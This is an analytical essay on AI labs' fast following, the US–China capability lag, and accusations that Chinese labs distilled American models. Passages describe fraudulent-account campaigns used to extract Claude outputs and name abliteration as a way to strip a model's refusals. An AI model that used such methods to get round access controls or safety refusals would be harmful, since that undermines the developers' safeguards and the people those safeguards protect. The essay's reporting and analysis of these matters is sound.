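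Companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning models even faster, and this time they fully matched them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but it did not publish the details. By 20 January 2025, four months later, DeepSeek's R1 had scored higher than o1-mini and o1-preview. The first closed rival to pass o1-mini did so a month after that. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it 98 days later. R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

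A footnote in the essay reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic released its first public one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than five months after that announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent a small part of that time understanding the idea and the rest turning it into a product.

By hiring a leader's staff, a follower learns what announcements leave out, such as which experiments failed and which details matter. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and others have gone to Mistral. It is hard to say how much time this saves, because outsiders cannot see what a new employee knows. The case of Thinking Machines suggests that experienced staff alone are not enough to put a company at the frontier.

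Publications spread ideas more slowly but are available to everyone, and the largest labs still follow the academic literature. DeepSeek, for instance, has published a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses less compute.

Finally, the follower has to run its own experiments, which are the expensive part, because a method that works in one lab's model rarely works in another's without adjustment. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI are often described as imitators, but they still use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of the models they release. If they could simply copy other labs' methods, most of those experiments would be unnecessary.

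The final training run then takes perhaps another three months, so the shortest gaps in the table cannot come from copying a released model. OpenAI did not build GPT-5.5 in the 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, or GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. In each case, both companies must have been working on similar models at the same time, with similar ideas and amounts of compute. This matters for predicting future leads because secrecy can delay a lab that copies a model, but does much less to delay one that is already developing one like it.

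### What a public leaderboard shows

If fast following is common, laggards should improve faster than leaders, and the gaps across the field should shrink. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) looked for both patterns in ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a chess-style rating, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

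For twelve developers with enough releases, they compared how much a new model improved in a category with how far the developer had previously been behind the best rival there. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

improvement = a + b + 0.48 × gap

Here *a* is the developer's usual improvement in that category, and *b* is the general improvement in that category in the same quarter. A developer that had been 10 points further behind therefore improved 4.8 points more. The relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers.

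Noise can produce part of such a result. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its developer will seem far behind and then seem to improve a lot next time. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone does not explain the pattern. They also found that the improvement depended mainly on the developer's own weakness in a category, not on an unusually strong rival. A lab that has neglected mathematics can make easy gains there even if nobody else has discovered anything new. So although the 0.48 is good evidence that laggards catch up, it is weak evidence that they do it by copying.

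The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Usage also became less concentrated on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. The effective number of developers in use there (a count that gives little weight to those with tiny shares) rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. A market heading toward a single winner should become more concentrated, although OpenRouter carries only a small part of all AI use.

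The ratings may exaggerate the convergence. They measure which answer people prefer, and people may be unable to tell two very good answers apart even if one model is much stronger at hard problems. On the ECI, by contrast, the gap between the best company and the fifth-best grew from 2.8 points in July 2024 to 6.1 points in August 2026. But the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 afterwards, so both gaps equal five to six months of progress. The 2024 scores are uncertain by several points. On this evidence, the leading companies are about as far apart in time as they were in 2024.

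Raman and colleagues also found that developers keep their strengths. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Models from Google and Meta, for example, were relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. In their theoretical model, companies can draw level without becoming alike because each further improvement in a skill costs more than the last, which helps those behind, while some companies remain better than others at producing a given skill. They don't claim that the leaderboard causes these patterns, since competition and technology change together.

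### Why followers rarely take first place

Fast following explains why leads are short, but not why only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place. One reason is that the leading labs also learn from their followers. They can read DeepSeek's papers, and they hire from universities and smaller companies at salaries few others can match. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. If an improvement makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with ten times as much compute as its rival still has ten times as much effective compute.

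The frontier also advances while a follower trains its model. Suppose a company fully understands a new method on the day the leader releases it, but needs three months to train a model with it. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier will have moved 3.5 points by the time the model is trained. To overtake the leader, the follower has to add something the leader doesn't have or train on a larger scale.

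The essay concludes that copying ideas cannot make up for the tenfold shortage of compute that many Chinese and open-weight developers face. As a rough guide to how much copying helps, it cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. That benefit is substantial, but far too small to replace most of a company's own research. According to the essay, training on a stronger model's outputs probably helps more than copying ideas, but still not enough to close the whole gap.

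Compute is also only a partial explanation, since Meta had plenty of it in April 2025 and still released a model 12 points behind the leader. But it helps explain why the membership of the leading group changes much less than the order within it. Companies with similar resources can reproduce one another's advances in a few months, while a company with far fewer resources is usually still catching up when the next advance arrives. Such a company could catch up by making a large discovery of its own, but so far the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models have all come from Google and OpenAI.

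## How far China trails the United States

Many of the companies that compete with about a tenth of the leaders' compute are Chinese. Epoch AI found around the start of 2026 that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every frontier model since then has also been American, up to and including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

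First place has therefore changed hands often but has always stayed in the United States. The national version of the winner-takes-all argument starts from a more durable lead than the company version. But whether the national lead supports the premise that a lead lasts or grows also depends on whether China's lag is growing or shrinking.

### The lag since 2024

The table shows a selection of Chinese models, each the best from China when it was released, with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The shorter lag in each row is measured from the first American frontier model with a higher score, and the longer lag from the last one with a lower score.

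| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American models just below and above | Lag at release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | below GPT-4 | at least 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Sep 2024 | 129.1 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0–4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | Jul 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3–4.0 |
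| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

China took a long time to match GPT-4, but its lag at release then fell to about four months or less, rose to around seven in late 2025, and fell again. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, or about two months of progress, so small changes in the lag may be noise. CAISI saw a widening gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, but The Decoder pointed out that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap.

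China's lag is shortest on the day a new leading Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next Chinese advance. At the end of March 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data still ranked between o3-pro and GPT-5, which put it eight to ten months behind.

### A gap of 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used data from that same month but reached a very different conclusion, that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figures. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 from votes on LM Arena, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

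The percentage means very little, because the zero on a chess-style rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing which models beat which. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary. At the end of that March, the best Chinese ECI score was 6% below the best American one, yet that difference corresponded to the gap of eight to ten months.

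A model with a 39-point advantage should win about 56% of its comparisons. According to Epoch AI, voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time. Those two models are four points apart on the ECI, or three to four months of progress at the recent rate. So a small difference in voter preference can correspond to a lag of months. The ECI gap in March was larger, at nine points, although Epoch AI had no score for the ByteDance model.

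The Stanford report also says that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. On the ECI, however, R1 was three points below o1, and no Chinese model has led since. Both accounts can be true if Chinese companies have caught up at writing answers that people like but are still behind on harder work. The Next Web exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed since May 2023, when it was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points. Those figures were differences in benchmark scores, which are not comparable with a ratio of two ratings.

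### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks.

Moonshot published its own scores for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out within the previous seven weeks. But scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, none tested hacking or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. Epoch AI ran its own test of K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

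Independent indices gave longer lags, but they disagreed with one another. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, about one and a half months behind by scaling01's calculation. scaling01 then used early results to estimate K3's ECI score, which fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, also between those two models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged in his newsletter, Interconnects, that K3 had cut a gap usually put at six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

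Training on familiar tests cannot fully explain K3's good scores. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model ranked second on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work built entirely from private files, with a rating of 1,543 to Fable 5's 1,574. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. An index that counts only final answers does not measure these disadvantages.

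The projected gap was longer than any of these lags. scaling01 used the trend for Chinese models as a group to project that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement in April, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and gave a date of late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the announcement.

### The models that followed

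At first the gap seemed to reopen. scaling01 had suspected in July that American labs were holding back much stronger models, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost nine ECI points above Kimi K3. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) describes more than two months in which Chinese companies released only small, fast models, while people in China asked whether the country's AI was finished.

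Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), ended the lull on 24 October. It scored three points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index, where the previous open-weight leader had been 12 behind. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind again, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports, because the American companies had released better models.

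The swing was smaller when measured in days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale designed for comparisons over time. On that index, K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out.

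This evidence suggests that scaling01's forecast was too slow. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5's ECI is slightly above the estimate for Mythos Preview. If the Progress Index is a fair guide, a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview in general ability less than seven months after Anthropic announced it. K3.1 Pro's lag might be longer on the ECI, since Kimi K3's was about two months longer there than on the Progress Index. But two extra months would still put K3.1 Pro at about the frontier of early July, when Fable 5 was the best released model.

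One set of results, from the sudo L7 test on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, goes against this. The test has 60 programming tasks that require the judgement of a very senior engineer, such as spotting hidden risks in an unfamiliar system. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, about half of Fable 5.1's 32.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%. With only 60 tasks, some of the difference could be chance, but a gap this large suggests that K3.1 Pro does not match Fable 5.1 in all kinds of work.

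Based on their August scores, two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were roughly five to eight months behind the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max reached an ECI of 156.4, and an update to DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 155.2, six points more than the original had in April. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

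The lag in hacking is harder to establish. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* set this estimate against the arrival of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. K3's general scores do not refute it, since British and American government testers found the model significantly below the leading American models at hacking. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest a shorter lag, because in June that model was level in cybersecurity with an American model only four months older. That figure measures how far back an American model of equal ability was released. If Amodei meant the time China would need to match Mythos Preview, his range runs from October 2026 to April 2027, counted from that model's announcement, and has not yet ended.

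K3.1 Pro cannot settle the question either, because Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports. Amodei also has a stake in the answer because he is a leading advocate of keeping advanced chips from China.

### A tenth of the compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. The Stanford report puts private investment in AI that year at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it cautions that the Chinese figure probably leaves out a lot of state money. Despite having so much less to spend, Chinese companies have not fallen further and further behind.

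Part of the answer is arithmetic. A fixed ratio of compute produces a fixed delay so long as both sides grow at the same rate:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Compute here means effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows tenfold a year on both sides. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is then always 12 months behind. If the follower can make each chip do three times as much useful work, its shortfall drops to a factor of 3.3 and its lag to about six months. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the real ratio of US to Chinese compute has not changed much over time, and that this is why the lag hasn't either.

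American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, help keep the ratio high. Chinese companies get around them in part by smuggling chips and renting capacity through cloud services. Lambert has heard that skirting the controls gives Chinese labs meaningful amounts of compute for training, but says that outsiders have very little means of measuring how much.

Chinese labs can also put a larger share of their compute into training because they have had fewer customers to serve. This advantage shrinks as they gain customers. After K3 came out, Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscriptions, which suggests that it didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

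Efficient design makes up some of the rest. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small networks and uses only a few at a time, in K3's case 16 out of 896. Moonshot says this and other changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. But such methods spread both ways between China and the United States. One of K3's main components is based on academic work from late 2024, and the American chip company Nvidia has used a related design. Training K3 efficiently also did not make it efficient to run. scaling01 points out that it is larger than some of the American models it beat and needs more reasoning to reach an answer.

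The evidence on talent is mixed. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to the Stanford report, with most of the fall in the latest year. But Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Lambert visited Moonshot and was impressed by its staff. Good researchers can choose better experiments, but they still need chips to run them, and Moonshot's staff were shocked to hear that a single researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand high-end chips to work with.

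Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably also narrows the shortfall, though Epoch AI thinks it does not close the whole factor of ten.

### Widening or narrowing

Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". His view deserves some weight because he runs a Chinese competitor. The lags at release did not grow over the following months, but the gap could plausibly widen in the longer run. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Epoch AI describes this construction programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Export controls and weaker domestic chip-making keep Chinese companies from building on this scale. If the tenfold ratio became thirtyfold, the lag would grow by almost six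 months under the formula above.

The argument that the gap will narrow depends mostly on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but increasingly likely to narrow after that as China's own chips improve. China already has the electricity to run more chips. Its reserve of generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, while underinvestment in the American grid could delay new data centres. But this spare power is of limited use until China has enough chips.

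Extending trend lines has been a poor way to choose between these forecasts. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index to zero around 3 December, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had not taken the extrapolation seriously, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. scaling01's extrapolations have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

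The lag also depends on how much China wants to close it. Chan, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for industry, health care, science and government. Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push in the latest Five-Year Plan. If China's government decided to race, it could direct far more money and power to a few labs than they have had so far.

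Once AI systems do much of the research, the lag may change even if the ratio of compute stays constant. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes experiments run faster on AI chips, so Chinese labs already have some of the tools that could speed up their own work. But if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies still has an advantage. Epoch AI warns that companies with more compute could use the extra copies to pull further ahead in research, and expects this effect, so far modest, to become important within a few years.

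## Distillation: training on a rival's outputs

American security agencies think Chinese companies keep up using so little compute mainly because they train their models on the outputs of American ones. This technique is called distillation. A developer sends many prompts, such as programming tasks, to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the teacher writes out before its solution, because the student can then learn how to reach the solution as well as what it is.

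### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who introduced the term distillation in 2015, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, this classical method minimises the following loss at each step:

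loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The teacher's probability for token v is p(v), calculated from its raw scores z, and the student's is q(v), calculated the same way. T is the temperature. Setting it above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so the student learns more from tokens to which the teacher gave low probability. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

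Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. In classical distillation the student learns both numbers. But the customers of a closed model usually see only the text it writes, so a rival has to use a simpler loss:

loss = −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote

If the teacher completes the sentence 100 times, it will write "Canberra" about 90 times and "Sydney" about eight. Averaged over many answers, the simpler loss therefore equals the classical loss at a temperature of 1. The student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more examples. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this text-only method, although both sides in the dispute over Chinese models use the term.

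A developer can also use the stronger model as a judge. The student attempts a task, the judge grades the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to repeat whatever earned a high grade. Because the student writes its own answers, it can find solutions that the judge would not have written. But the developer has to pay for a grade on every attempt.

### How much compute it saves

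DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
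| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student is much smaller than its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. It still scored only about three points below R1 on MATH, but nine points below it on GPQA. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on AIME, and on GPQA it did only somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing.

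The savings in compute vary just as much by test. Epoch AI found that these students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach their GPQA scores, but at least a hundred times less to reach their MATH scores. It therefore looked at broader sets of benchmarks. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so a sixfold saving is an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and they are only slightly worse on many benchmarks. The evidence is patchy, but Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, though less than tenfold.

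A saving of that size could still matter a lot. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold saving is equivalent to more than eight months of growth. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because distillation saves compute on training a model but saves less on experiments, which use most of labs' compute.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had got access through resellers,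 who spread the requests over large networks of accounts.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and also used it as a judge. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

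Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, DeepSeek got only about 1 billion tokens from Claude. So Anthropic's figures are much stronger evidence that distillation helped MiniMax than that it helped DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek got far more from OpenAI.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

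In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Their joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation (2026) calls the technique the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can send millions of prompts to a rival's model and still do most of its model development itself.

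The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list cannot be right as it stands, because R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used some of the listed models for later versions of R1 and V3.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, since labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to rivals distilling its models without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also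 has a stake in how people interpret the Chinese advances, because it supports export controls. It argues that rapid Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models.

The US government has been quicker to accuse Chinese firms of distillation than to punish them for it. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October it had still not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select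 Committee on China recommended penalizing what they called illicit extraction.

### Does distillation explain the short gap?

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and opposes new restrictions on distillation, makes the strongest case against this explanation. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, he argued that distillation matters less than it used to. A few years ago, a developer could get close to the frontier by training on enough good answers. Now a model gains most of its ability from large-scale reinforcement learning. A teacher model's answers can prepare a student model for this stage, but the developer still needs hard practice tasks, reliable ways to check the results, and the chips to run the training.

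Lambert was responding to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more important because Chinese labs can use the best American models as judges. Lambert objected that a final training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Having a frontier model grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive, and might work no better than using a small model built for grading. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude support this objection, since they would have covered less than 1% of such a run even if all of them had been grades. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges weaken it, since cost evidently did not stop Alibaba from using Claude on that scale. However, one attempt at a long task can take dozens of exchanges, and Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for answers rather than grades.

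It is also unclear how much a student gains from having the best teacher. Lambert says the best open dataset of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old model, and that researchers who tried stronger teachers have not reliably got better students. Anthropic's experiments show that the form of the data matters. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Both students had the same teacher, so the results don't show whether a weaker teacher's full reasoning would have worked as well.

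It is harder to answer the podcast's argument that many more companies would have a model near the frontier if distillation were enough to produce one. Anyone can download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 and train on as many of their outputs as they like.

Lambert does think distillation can gain a Chinese lab a few months in a particular skill. Hacking may be an example. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. But Zhipu may have developed much of this ability through reinforcement learning, which suits hacking because an attack either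 works or fails.

Distillation therefore probably explains part of the short gap, and a larger part in the skills that Chinese companies targeted. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving and Lambert's of a few months are both rough estimates, but they are compatible. Neither supports the agencies' view that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

### What happens when leaders withhold their models

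A student model that only imitates its teacher cannot get far beyond it. The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the teacher's answers contain no solutions to problems the teacher cannot solve. A developer can do somewhat better by keeping only the answers that pass a check, or by combining the strengths of several teachers. To go much further, it has to add its own reinforcement learning or research.

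Imitation also starts late, because a rival cannot distil a model until it has access to that model. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced about five weeks after Fable 5's release. If so, Moonshot could only have used the data in the last stages of K3's training. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a model of Fable 5's class for almost five months.

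A leading lab can lengthen the delay by keeping its best models to itself or to chosen customers. Until those models are released, rivals have to train on the outputs of older ones. Brand expects labs to restrict frontier models in this way, while abilities just below the frontier become cheap and widely available. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models also lengthens the delay, though that was not its stated purpose.

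A lab that withholds a model gives up the revenue from it, and this protects the lab's lead only if other labs do the same. A distiller that can't get Anthropic's next model can still learn from OpenAI's. Withholding also doesn't stop a follower from improving through its own reinforcement learning.

A cheaper defence is to sell the model but hide its reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence that new protections for Claude's reasoning had reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It said it had also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away paying traffic. Anthropic urged other companies to build similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a model with weaker ones.

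If distillation is a major reason the gap is short, these defences should widen it. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came close to the frontier in late October, but Moonshot could have trained it on data from before the defences. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese labs depend on American models, but it comes from a single anonymous source and concerns one company.

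A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from losing access to American models' outputs and how much from losing access to chips.

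## Open-weight releases

Hiding a model's reasoning or closing suspicious accounts does not protect an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy of its weights, or trained parameters, on their own computers. The developer can never recall those copies. Rivals with enough chips to run the best open-weight model never have to use anything worse, so a leader can be ahead of them by at most the gap between its own model and that one.

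According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also alter the model. CAISI mentions abliteration, one of several methods for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests.

Latecomers can also start from a model they are free to alter. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is further training on particular kinds of task, after a model has learned from a huge body of text. Other developers could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried the same, though without Zhipu's data and staff.

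But a latecomer cannot learn from the weights alone how to build the next model. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Latecomers also need their own chips to run the weights, and a model as large as Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive hardware. People with a single consumer graphics card can run only smaller, less capable models, although Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year.

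### How far the floor is below the frontier

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from two to ten months. Most use general indices such as the ECI, but some use narrower tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's separate hacking index to place GLM-5.3. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

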